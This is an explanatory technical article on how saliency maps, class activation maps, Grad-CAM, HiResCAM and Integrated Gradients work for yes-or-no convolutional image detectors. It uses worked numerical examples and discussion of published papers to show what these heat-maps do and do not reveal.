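# Saliency and class activation maps for yes-or-no detection in convolutional networks

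## How a network answers "present" or "absent", and how heat-maps are made from the answer

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes the pixels of an image through a series of layers to produce one or a few numbers. Training fits the settings of these layers to labelled examples. Many such networks detect whether one thing is present in an image, such as a tumour in a scan, mildew on a leaf or a cat in a photograph. The output is one number for the whole image, which does not show which parts of the image led to it. Saliency maps and class activation maps are heat-maps that attempt to show this. They give each region of the image a value for its part in the network's output, and software then paints the values over the image in colour, usually red for high and blue for low.

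The main methods date from 2013 to 2017. Their inventors worked mostly with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into a thousand classes. Some of the reasons they gave for their choices assume many classes and need to be re-examined for a detector with only two possible answers.

### From pixels to a presence score

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. This operation is called convolution, and the sums from all positions form a new grid called the filter's feature map. Usually, a rectifier, or ReLU, then replaces every negative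 value with zero, and max pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a classic network that takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels as input. The first layer has 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time, and pooling reduces its output to 96 feature maps of 55 by 55. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's maps, and the fifth ends in 256 maps of only 6 by 6 positions. Later layers respond to more complex patterns but locate them less precisely. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth. One fifth-layer map responded to the grass in the background of pictures whose foregrounds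 had little in common.

For heat-maps, most depends on what happens between the last feature maps and the answer. In the classic design, fully connected layers take over, in which every unit draws on every position of every map at once. Many later networks use global average pooling instead: each feature map shrinks to a single number, its average over all positions. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. Then

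$$F^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij},\qquad z=b+\sum_k w_k F^k .$$

The number $z$ is the presence score, also known as the logit. Where the weight $w_k$ is positive, activity in map $k$ raises the score, and where it is negative, activity lowers it. The bias $b$ is a constant that enters the sum whatever the image shows. A sigmoid function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, where users read it as a probability:

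$$p=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

In the last step, the network answers "present" if $p$ exceeds a decision threshold and "absent" otherwise. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a presence score of 0. A clinic that prefers false alarms to missed cases may lower the threshold to 0.2, which corresponds to a score of about −1.4. Heat-maps depict the score, and none of the formulas below contains the threshold, so moving the threshold can change the answer without changing the map.

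For example, suppose the last layer has two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. The first has the value 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, and the second has 2 in both bottom corners and 0 in the top row, so both average to 1. With weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the presence score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The sigmoid turns this into 0.62, which is above the usual threshold, so the network answers "present".

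Real networks of this kind can be nearly as simple. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes largely written by an AI model, Birchfield (2026) trains one on 300 small photographs of cats and 300 of automobiles. The network reduces each picture to 16 pooled values and one raw score, and it gets 86.5% of the test pictures right.

During training, each image comes with only a label $y$, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and nothing marks where the target is. Training adjusts all the filters and weights to lower the binary cross-entropy, $-[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$, a penalty that grows large when the network is confident and wrong. Any pattern that helps separate the two groups of images lowers this penalty, wherever the pattern appears in the image.

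### One output, two outputs, many outputs

Instead of one score, a designer can give the network two, $s_1$ for "present" and $s_0$ for "absent", and turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, the standard choice for many-class networks:

$$p=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_0}}=\sigma(s_1-s_0).$$

The right-hand side is the sigmoid again, with the difference between the two outputs as the presence score. The two-output design feels natural when "no" refers to a particular thing, as in cat against automobile, and a little odd when "no" means only that the tumour is absent. The one-output and two-output designs are equivalent for the answer but not for heat-maps. The answer determines only the difference between the two outputs, so a heat-map made from one output alone is ambiguous to that extent.

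A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so a network for such images has one output per finding. Each output has its own weights, sigmoid and threshold, but all outputs share the same feature maps. The probabilities need not add up to 1, and any number of answers can be "present". Each finding is therefore a separate yes-or-no question, and its heat-map is computed from its score alone.

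In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh (2025) add a bank of such outputs to already trained softmax networks to get better maps. They train each output as an independent binary classifier. Each ImageNet training image belongs to exactly one class, so it is a positive example for one output and a negative example for the other 999, and they weight the loss to offset this imbalance. In multi-label detectors generally, the "absent" images for one finding are similarly varied and include images full of other findings.

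### Five ways to draw a map

The most direct way to find out whether a region matters is to cover it up. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image, ran the network afresh at every stop, and recorded the probability of the correct class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, record the fall in the score itself:

$$O(r)=z(I)-z(I_{\setminus r}),$$

where $I_{\setminus r}$ is the image $I$ with region $r$ masked. The value of an occlusion map is the amount by which the score drops when this particular patch hides this particular region, and it is negative where hiding the region makes the score go up. The patch is a matter of choice. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and preferred 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance.

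Early occlusion tests also showed that a strong response inside a network does not guarantee that the output depends on it. In one picture that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on a car, while the output depended most on the wheel. In another, the most active map responded to faces, but covering the dog was what lowered the probability.

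Covering every position in turn means running the network hundreds or thousands of times. A gradient is far cheaper. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the observation that if the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A real network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

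$$z(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b',\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},\qquad M_{ij}=\max_{c}\,|w_{ijc}| .$$

Here $b'$ is a constant and $c$ runs over the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives all the derivatives. The saliency map's value at each pixel is how steeply the score would change with a small change in that pixel, measured in whichever colour channel has the largest effect. The absolute value removes the sign, so the map does not distinguish pixels whose brightening would raise the score from those whose brightening would lower it.

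Simonyan and colleagues used the class score before the softmax. For a companion method, they explained that they avoided the softmax probability because it can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. This reason doesn't apply to a network with a single sigmoid output, which has no other classes. The practice has continued anyway, and Birchfield uses the score before the sigmoid in a one-output network.

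A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, and there the function may be flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives $x$ no importance, although nothing else could have produced the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole way from a baseline image $x'$, usually a black one, to the actual image $x$:

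$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral from gradients computed on a series of progressively less dimmed copies of the image; 20 to 300 copies are usually enough to come within 5%. $F$ is the network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues use the probability, but the formula works equally well for the presence score. Each pixel's value is its share of the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, and the shares add up to exactly that difference. These values are called attributions.

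The attributions keep their sign. In a retinal photograph given to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the non-zero values were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, positive along the rims and negative inside. The drawback is that the attributions depend on a baseline. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero attribution, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. If the object to be detected is black, its pixels therefore get no attribution, however much the network relies on them.

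Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the feature maps and leaves the pixels alone. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that in a network with global average pooling one may weight the maps first and average afterwards:

$$M_{ij}=\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij},\qquad z=b+\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}.$$

Each value in the map, multiplied by the constant $1/Z$, is the amount that position adds to the presence score, or subtracts from it if the value is negative. In the toy network, the map's values are 8 in the top left corner, 0 in the top right and −2 in both bottom corners. Their average is 1, and adding the bias gives the score of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues sum the activations instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so the values in their map sum exactly to the score.

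Class activation mapping requires a particular architecture, so Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from existing networks and retrained what was left. This lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points in most cases. They also removed some of the last convolutional layers, because objects could be located better with maps on a 13 by 13 or 14 by 14 grid than with maps on the 7 by 7 grid of the original GoogLeNet, a standard network at the time.

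Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, does away with the surgery. Where there are no ready-made weights $w_k$, it uses the gradient of the score with respect to each feature map, averaged over positions:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The Grad-CAM value at each position is a weighted sum of the channel activations there, with negative sums set to zero. Each channel's weight, $\alpha_k$, is the average sensitivity of the score to that channel. In a network with global average pooling, $\alpha_k$ equals $w_k/Z$, and Grad-CAM is CAM with negative values set to zero. The toy map becomes 2 in the top left corner and 0 in the other three.

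The reason for the cut comes from networks with many classes. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative positions probably belong to other categories in the picture, and their localisation error on ImageNet rose from about 60% to 75% without the rectifier. A detector with one output has no other categories, so a negative total is evidence for "absent", which the standard map does not show.

Five formulas can give different maps for the same score and image because they measure different things. Selvaraju and colleagues used 2,510 photographs to compare the regions that various maps marked with the regions that changed the score when covered. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM had the highest correlation of the methods compared, which they took as a sign that it reflects the network more closely than its rivals.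 But 0.254 is still low, and a user who switches methods will probably see a different map.

### From a coarse grid to a coloured overlay

A CAM or Grad-CAM map is the same size as the last feature maps, so software has to enlarge it to cover the image. For a 14 by 14 grid and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell becomes a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The software generally uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between the cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest values. This produces the soft, round glow typical of these maps but adds no detail to the grid. Each cell's activation also depends on a larger part of the image than the square it covers, because the filters of successive layers overlap. Grad-CAM can miss thin objects. When it missed some bicycles, Selvaraju and colleagues suspected that the coarse grid was the cause.

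Next comes rescaling. The program subtracts the smallest value in the map from every value and divides by the range,

$$\tilde M_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}-\min M}{\max M-\min M},$$

so that each map runs from 0 to 1 and fills the colour scale. A recent plant-disease classifier shows the routine as it now stands. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) takes a Grad-CAM map, rescales it to the range from 0 to 1, stretches it bilinearly to 224 by 224, colours it from blue to red and blends it with the photograph at half opacity.

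Rescaling discards the absolute size of the values, so a map with a peak of 8 and a map with a peak of 0.008 can produce the same picture. Every map that is not completely flat gets a red spot somewhere, even if the network found almost nothing in the image. In one test, Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a category as absent from the image if its map's highest value was below a threshold, which is possible only with the values from before rescaling.

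Rescaling also shifts the zero point when the map has kept its negative values. The toy CAM map of 8, 0, −2 and −2 becomes 1, 0.2, 0 and 0. The corner that had no effect on the score now looks faintly warm, and the two corners that lowered the score look as if they had no effect.

### The usual reading, and what it takes for granted

People tend to describe these maps as showing what the network sees. Birchfield describes a bright pixel in a saliency map as one the network is "looking at". In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on traffic signs and concluded from a CAM map of a no-entry sign that the network "is seeing the white stripe". For a detector, this interpretation means that the network answered "present" because of the highlighted region.

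Some recent applied work claims less for its maps. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) shows a Grad-CAM map for one correctly classified leaf. It interprets the map as indicating the regions that contributed most to the class score, and explicitly does not treat it as an outline of the symptoms. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) makes its maps from one network in the ensemble and does not use them in any decision. Each map is computed for the class that network predicted, so what it shows depends on the network's answer.

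*Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM* (2026) uses Grad-CAM as an "indirect plausibility check". Heat on the cheeks, forehead or chin counts as weak evidence that the prediction rests on relevant pixels, while heat on hair or background counts as a warning, even if the grade is right. This modest use still assumes that the network relied on the areas the map highlights.

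Confidence in these maps comes partly from tests of localisation, which measure how well a map coincides with the object as people have outlined it. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest region in which the CAM map exceeded 20% of its maximum. They counted a picture as a failure if none of the network's five best guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. Their error on ImageNet was 37.1%, against 46.4% for gradient saliency. The CAM network had learnt from labels alone, yet its error was close to the 34.2% of AlexNet, an older network that had been given boxes in training.

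Localisation differs from faithfulness, however. A map is faithful if it marks only the regions that the network's output depends on, and all of them. If the heat lies on the cushion beside the cat, the map may be unfaithful, or the network may actually rely on the cushion. Sundararajan and colleagues faced this difficulty when evaluating attributions. They turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the method's faults from the network's faults and from the side effects of altering the image.

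To get from a warm patch over the cat's head to "the network said yes because of the head", a reader has to assume five things:

1. The evidence has a place. Blur, contrast or overall brightness can bear on the score too, and they belong to the image as a whole.
2. The bright region raised the score. It did not lower it, and it is not just a spot where small changes would have a large effect in either direction.
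3. The score depends on the region, so that without it the score would have been clearly lower.
4. The region is the thing that the label names. What counted was the head, and not a collar or a patch of sofa in the same few cells of the grid.
5. A dim region did not matter.

An experimenter can put each of these to the test.

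## What the mathematics says a heat-map shows

Some of these assumptions can be checked with algebra. In a network that ends with global average pooling and a single presence score, the class activation map breaks the score down exactly by grid cell, and a reader can verify the sum by hand. Adding a second output, or further layers between the feature maps and the score, makes the breakdown less exact, and mapping the grid cells back to pixels reduces its exactness even more.

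### How the score splits into cells

The presence score is the mean of the class activation map plus the bias, because weighting the feature maps before averaging gives the same total as weighting them afterwards:

$$z=b+\sum_k w_k\Big(\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}\Big)=b+\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Big)=b+\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}.$$

Take a two-by-two grid with two channels. Channel A is 4 at the top left, channel B is 2 at the bottom right, and all other values are 0. The weights are 3 for A and −2 for B, and the bias is −1. The map is

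$$M=\begin{pmatrix}12&0\\0&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its mean is 2, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The sigmoid turns this into 0.73, and the network answers "present".

Dividing each value by the number of cells gives that cell's contribution to the score. The top left adds 3, and the bottom right and the bias each subtract 1. Because $z$ is the logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$, adding 3 multiplies the network's odds of "present" by about 20, and each subtraction of 1 divides them by about 2.7. The resulting odds are about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73.

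In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) doubted that even experts would understand their best description of a CAM cell's value, which was a feature value from before the pooling and the softmax, relative to the largest value in the image. They also object that CAM violates completeness, the requirement that attributions add up to the output. Both criticisms are fair for the maps they considered, which come from softmax networks and have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the raw map of a one-output detector, however, each cell's value is $Z$ times its contribution to the log-odds, and these contributions plus the bias add up to the score.

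The usual display sets negative values to zero, which removes the −4 and leaves a map with 12 in one corner and zero elsewhere. The mean of that map is 3, which with the bias would give a score of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The display therefore overstates the network's evidence for "present". It also makes the bottom right corner look irrelevant, although the score would rise from 1 to 2 if channel B were zero there. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure of sensitivity, the requirement that only places that do not affect the output have a value of zero.

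Even in the unclipped map, the zero point is arbitrary, because the bias belongs to no cell. If both feature maps were blank, the score would be −1 and the probability 0.27, but the map would be all zeros. One could just as well add the bias to every cell, which gives 11, −1, −1 and −5, with a mean equal to the score. The two empty cells would then count as mild evidence for "absent". CAM leaves the bias out and so compares every cell with one in which no channel is active. This comparison is natural if channels become active when they detect something. It is less natural under encoded absence, where a channel is inactive because a concept is present, and its inactivity affects the answer even though the cell shows 0.

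A positive value also doesn't prove that the feature is related to the target, because training can give weight to a suppressor variable, which is useful only for cancelling noise in another feature. The decomposition describes the sum correctly but doesn't show why training produced those weights.

### One output, two answers

With a single output, the probability of "absent" is

$$1-\sigma(z)=\sigma(-z).$$

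The score for "absent" is therefore $-z$, with the signs of every weight and the bias reversed, and its map is $-M$. In the example, the "absent" map has −12 at the top left and 4 at the bottom right. The two maps contain the same information, so a signed display of either one is enough. If negative values are set to zero, however, the "present" map shows only the top left corner and the "absent" map shows only the bottom right, so a reader who sees only one map misses the evidence for the other answer.

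A saliency map made from absolute gradients is the same for "present" and "absent". The gradient of the "absent" score, $-z$, is minus the gradient of the "present" score, $z$, and taking the absolute value removes the difference in sign.

Keeping the gradient's sign does not reliably separate evidence for "present" from evidence for "absent", because the sign only indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the presence score. Suppose a network detects dark moles on pale skin. Brightening a mole's pixels would lower the score, so their gradients are negative, even though the mole is the evidence for "present". *A matter of attitude* (Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda, 2023) therefore splits the saliency map in two. The positive map contains the pixels that would raise the score if they were brighter, and the negative map contains those that would raise it if they were darker.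 For a one-output detector, explaining "absent" instead of "present" swaps the two maps.

Llorente and colleagues tested the split on networks with ten classes. They blackened pixels in order of importance and recorded how many predictions stayed the same, so a smaller area under the curve means that predictions changed sooner. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the area fell from 0.23 with the ordinary saliency map to 0.14 with the positive one. For a large pre-trained network on a subset of ImageNet, it fell from 0.49 to 0.37. Some of this gain is built into the test, because darkening a pixel with a positive gradient lowers the score by definition, at least for a small change, while the ordinary map also includes pixels whose darkening would raise it. The experiment also shows that the gradient's sign still generally predicts the direction of the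 effect when the change is as large as turning a pixel black.

Whether to explain the score or the probability matters little for gradients in a one-output network. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial I}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial I},$$

and $p(1-p)$ is the same positive number for every pixel. It is 0.25 when the network is undecided, 0.20 in the example and 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. Rescaling the map cancels it, so the two pictures are identical. The same holds for Grad-CAM. The one practical danger is extreme confidence. Above a score of about 18, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, the factor becomes zero, and the map made from the probability is blank.

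The choice between explaining the score and explaining the probability matters more for methods that use more than very small changes to the image. Hiding a region that contributes 3 to the score lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.12 if the score was 1, but only from 0.9997 to 0.993 if it was 8. Within one occlusion map, the regions rank the same either way because the sigmoid always rises with the score, but the relative sizes of their values differ. In Integrated Gradients, the factor $p(1-p)$ varies along the path from the baseline to the image, so even the ranking of the pixels can change.

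Rescaling a heat-map to the range from 0 to 1 can also hide a change in the network's answer. In the two-by-two example, dividing all the activations by ten gives map values of 1.2 and −0.4, with a mean of 0.2. The score is then −0.8 and the probability 0.31, so the answer becomes "absent". The rescaled heat-map is the same as before, because it doesn't show the bias, which now outweighs the mean. A rescaled map needs the score printed beside it, and preferably the range of the original values as well.

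### Two outputs: only the difference counts

Now give the same network two outputs and a softmax. The "present" output keeps the weights 3 and −2 and the bias of −1, and the "absent" output has zeros throughout. Its score is always 0, so the difference is still 1 and the probability still 0.73. In general,

$$s_1-s_0=(b_1-b_0)+\sum_k\big(w^1_k-w^0_k\big)F^k ,$$

so any amount added to both sets of weights leaves every answer as it was.

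Suppose we add 3 to both outputs' weights for channel B. The channel's average activation is 0.5, so both scores go up by 1.5, from 1 and 0 to 2.5 and 1.5. The table shows the value of the bottom right cell, where channel B is active.

| | B's weight for "present" | B's weight for "absent" | Cell in "present" map | Cell in "absent" map | Difference | Probability of "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
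| Before | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0.73 |
| After | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0.73 |

In the "present" map, the cell has changed from evidence against "present" to evidence for it, and no test of the network's answers could detect the change. The "absent" map shows what happened, because the same cell now supports "absent" even more strongly, but people rarely print both maps.

Oh and Noh, whose sigmoid outputs were an earlier example of many separate detectors, built their method around this problem. They distinguish two effects of a change like the one above. In an "additive logit shift", the change brightens or dims part of the map. In "sign collapse", it turns positive weights negative and a highlighted region vanishes. The same operation produces both effects, and whether a sign flips depends only on the size of the shift.

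Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) had already described a more general form of the problem in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They add an arbitrary function of the image, $g(I)$, to all the scores before the softmax. The probabilities and the training loss stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of $g$, which can be anything. They conclude that the gradient of an individual score is meaningless on its own. A year later, Kim and colleagues made the same point for CAM by adding a constant to every cell. They noted that subtracting the map's minimum before rescaling removes the constant. This would not remove Oh and Noh's shift, which follows the pattern of a feature map and so changes some cells more than others.

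In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) applied the algebra to VGG19, a standard network trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to all the scores. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image. Its Grad-CAM maps, computed from the scores before the softmax, highlighted the top left corner whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not repair the network, because the loss does not depend on the added term.

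This shows what a tampered network can do, but not how far ordinary training produces such shifts. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different gradients of the scores before the softmax. Yet gradient maps from ordinary networks look orderly, even though nothing in the loss requires it. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. In their experiments, networks trained to improve that model had better-structured gradients.

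For two outputs there is also a simpler reason for order, at least in the last layer. The gradients of the cross-entropy with respect to the two weights for channel $k$ are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w^1_k}=(p-y)F^k,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w^0_k}=-(p-y)F^k .$$

Each training step subtracts from one weight what it adds to the other, so their sum keeps its starting value unless training uses weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which pulls the sum towards zero. If the sum is zero, the "present" map is half the map of the difference, the "absent" map is the same with its signs reversed, and the two-output network behaves like the one-output network. The shift therefore matters mainly where the random starting weights are large compared with what training has added, as they may be after a short round of fine-tuning, or where someone has edited the network.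 Anyone with the weights can check for the shift by adding the two sets together.

### A new branch, or a subtraction

Oh and Noh's remedy is to freeze the original network and train a new branch of sigmoid outputs, with its own weights, on the same feature maps. The softmax still picks the class, but the heat-map for that class comes from the new branch. In that branch, adding a constant to all the scores would change the probabilities and therefore the loss.

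Oh and Noh presented the method at the British Machine Vision Conference in November 2025, with tests on 200 species of birds (the CUB collection) and 196 models of cars (Stanford Cars). For their main measure, average drop, they multiply the image by the heat-map, which darkens the cold regions, and record the percentage by which confidence in the predicted class falls, so lower is better. For CAM on the birds, with the standard network ResNet-50, the new branch reduced the average drop from 44.17% to 13.86%. For CAM on the cars, with the older VGG-16, it increased the drop from 31.45% to 43.58%. Two other variants of CAM also got worse on the birds with VGG-16, by about three and four points. In discussing the results, Oh and Noh describe those two as minor reversals but do not mention the twelve-point loss on the cars. Still, most of the comparisons favour the new branch, several by more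 than 25 points.

Average drop favours any method that spreads its heat more widely, because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image untouched and scores a perfect zero. Oh and Noh describe their maps as covering the full object where the originals covered only the most distinctive part, so some of the improvement may come from this bias. Their results on localisation, which does penalise heat outside the object, are mixed. With VGG-16, the share of ImageNet pictures with both the right class and a good enough box rose from 37.04% to 44.68% for Grad-CAM, but only from 43.13% to 43.14% for CAM. With ResNet-50, the share for Grad-CAM fell by 0.8 points.

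A more basic objection is that the new branch is a different classifier from the one that made the prediction. It has its own weights and its own loss, so it may not agree with the softmax on a given image. The tables show how well its maps perform, but not how often the two branches agree. Both branches use the same feature maps, which limits how much they can differ, but CAM combines those maps using the classifier's weights, which are different in the new branch. With 200 species the difference can be substantial. If a photograph could show either of two long-billed birds, the bill is good evidence for each of them against the other 198 species, so it will raise both sigmoid outputs, but it doesn't explain why the softmax scored one bird higher than the other.

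With only two classes, the objection is weak and the remedy adds little. Oh and Noh weight positive examples by $1-1/C$ and negative ones by $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For $C=2$ both weights are one half, and the loss is ordinary binary cross-entropy. On fixed feature maps, the sigmoid output for "present" then has the same optimum as the difference between the two softmax outputs. If both reach it, the new weights are $w^1_k-w^0_k$, which subtraction gives without further training. In practice, weight decay or early stopping can make the trained weights differ from the subtracted ones. Subtraction then has the advantage of describing the classifier that made the decision.

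The new branch can also show negative evidence as positive. To keep only positive evidence, Oh and Noh set negative weights to zero before adding up the feature maps, whereas standard Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero afterwards. Suppose a cell has a value of 1 in channel A and 2 in channel B, with the same weights as before, 3 and −2. Its total is 3 − 4 = −1, so the cell lowers the score. With the negative weight set to zero, the total becomes 3, and the heat-map marks the cell as positive evidence.

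Mapping the difference of the two scores is straightforward:

$$M^{\text{diff}}_{ij}=\sum_k\big(w^1_k-w^0_k\big)A^k_{ij}.$$

Anything added to both outputs cancels in the difference $s_1-s_0$. In the table above, the bottom right cell is −4 in both rows, so it contributes nothing to the difference. Gradient methods can use the gradient of $s_1-s_0$ or the gradient of the softmax probability, which is the same gradient multiplied by $p(1-p)$.

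In *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), Wang and Wang proposed a version of this for any number of classes, reasoning that features important for one class may also be important for others. They subtract the maps for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class, weighting each by its class's probability among the alternatives. With two classes there is only one alternative, so the formula reduces to the plain difference between the two maps. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the work with their own code. They found an error in an equation and could not reproduce the look of the original heat-maps, but their numerical results followed the same pattern.

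Eriksson and colleagues ran one experiment that is close to a yes-or-no decision. They took pictures of birds for which the network gave at least 10% probability to a second species, and measured each of the top two species' share of their combined probability. The first species' share averaged 0.712 and the second's 0.288. They then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM, without its rectifier, marked as positive for the second species. If those regions favoured the second species over the first, its share should rise. It rose to 0.461 with the single-score map and to 0.759 with the contrast map. The single-score maps for the two species differed mostly in intensity, while the contrast maps were almost complementary, as the algebra for two outputs predicts.

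*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reaches a compatible result for CAM-type methods, which performed better on probabilities than on the scores before the softmax. Methods such as Integrated Gradients did better on the scores. A likely reason is that the probability flattens near 0 and 1, so much of the path from baseline to image contributes almost nothing. The difference $s_1-s_0$ cancels any shift common to both scores and doesn't flatten.

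Kim and colleagues went further and rebuilt the end of the network. Their design, CALM, estimates how likely each cell is to hold the decisive cue and, for each cell separately, how likely each class is. A cell's value in a class's heat-map is the probability that the cue was in that cell and that the class is correct. The values in each map add up to the network's output for that class without any rescaling. With two classes, a cell's "present" and "absent" values add up to the probability that the cue was in that cell, so evidence against one class appears as heat in the other class's map, never as a negative number. CALM loses some classification accuracy and cannot be applied to a network that is already trained.

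### When one weight per channel is too few

So far each channel has had a single weight for the whole grid. That is true with global average pooling. If the last layer is instead fully connected to the feature maps, every position of every channel has a weight of its own:

$$z=b+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}.$$

Grad-CAM still uses one number per channel, the average of the gradients, and the gradients here are the weights $w^k_{ij}$.

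For example, a channel on a 2×2 grid might have an activation of 4 at the top left and bottom right, and 0 elsewhere. If its weight is 3 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 in the other two cells, the top left adds 12 to the score and the bottom right subtracts 4. Grad-CAM uses the average weight, 0.5, so its value is 2 in both corners. The map shows the two corners as equally warm, even though the bottom right lowered the score. A cell with a weight of zero would look just as warm if its activation were also 4.

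Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then adds up the channels:

$$H_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

In the example this gives 12 and −4. Draelos and Carin prove that any network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer adds up these values to get the score. The sum of the map plus the bias is $z$, and the positive cells raised it.

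In networks with global average pooling followed by one fully connected layer, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, HiResCAM produces the same heat-map as CAM and Grad-CAM because all the gradients within a channel are equal. The fault in Grad-CAM therefore does not affect these common detectors, as long as the user computes the map at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for HiResCAM or Grad-CAM when a network ends in several fully connected layers. The rectifiers between those layers make the score a non-linear function of the feature maps, so the gradient predicts the score's response only for small changes in those maps.

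To measure how much Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, and trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of objects. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations that the network used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was always zero, as the proof guarantees, because the locations used are defined as the ones HiResCAM computes.

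People who compared the maps tended to favour the less faithful ones. In 3,750 judgements, crowd workers found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. In the modified ResNet, its maps also overlapped better with human outlines of the objects, with an average of 31.8% against 29.1%. Averaging over the grid spreads heat to wherever a channel is active, so a channel that responds to dogs highlights more of the dog. In chest CT scans, the same spreading put heat on the heart and the body wall for lung findings, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

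Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use part of the image. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps are 14-by-14 grids, and permanently set to zero all weights from the bottom nine rows to the next layer. As a result, the lowest 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels had no influence on the output. After training on ImageNet, the network still had the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the zeroed weights.

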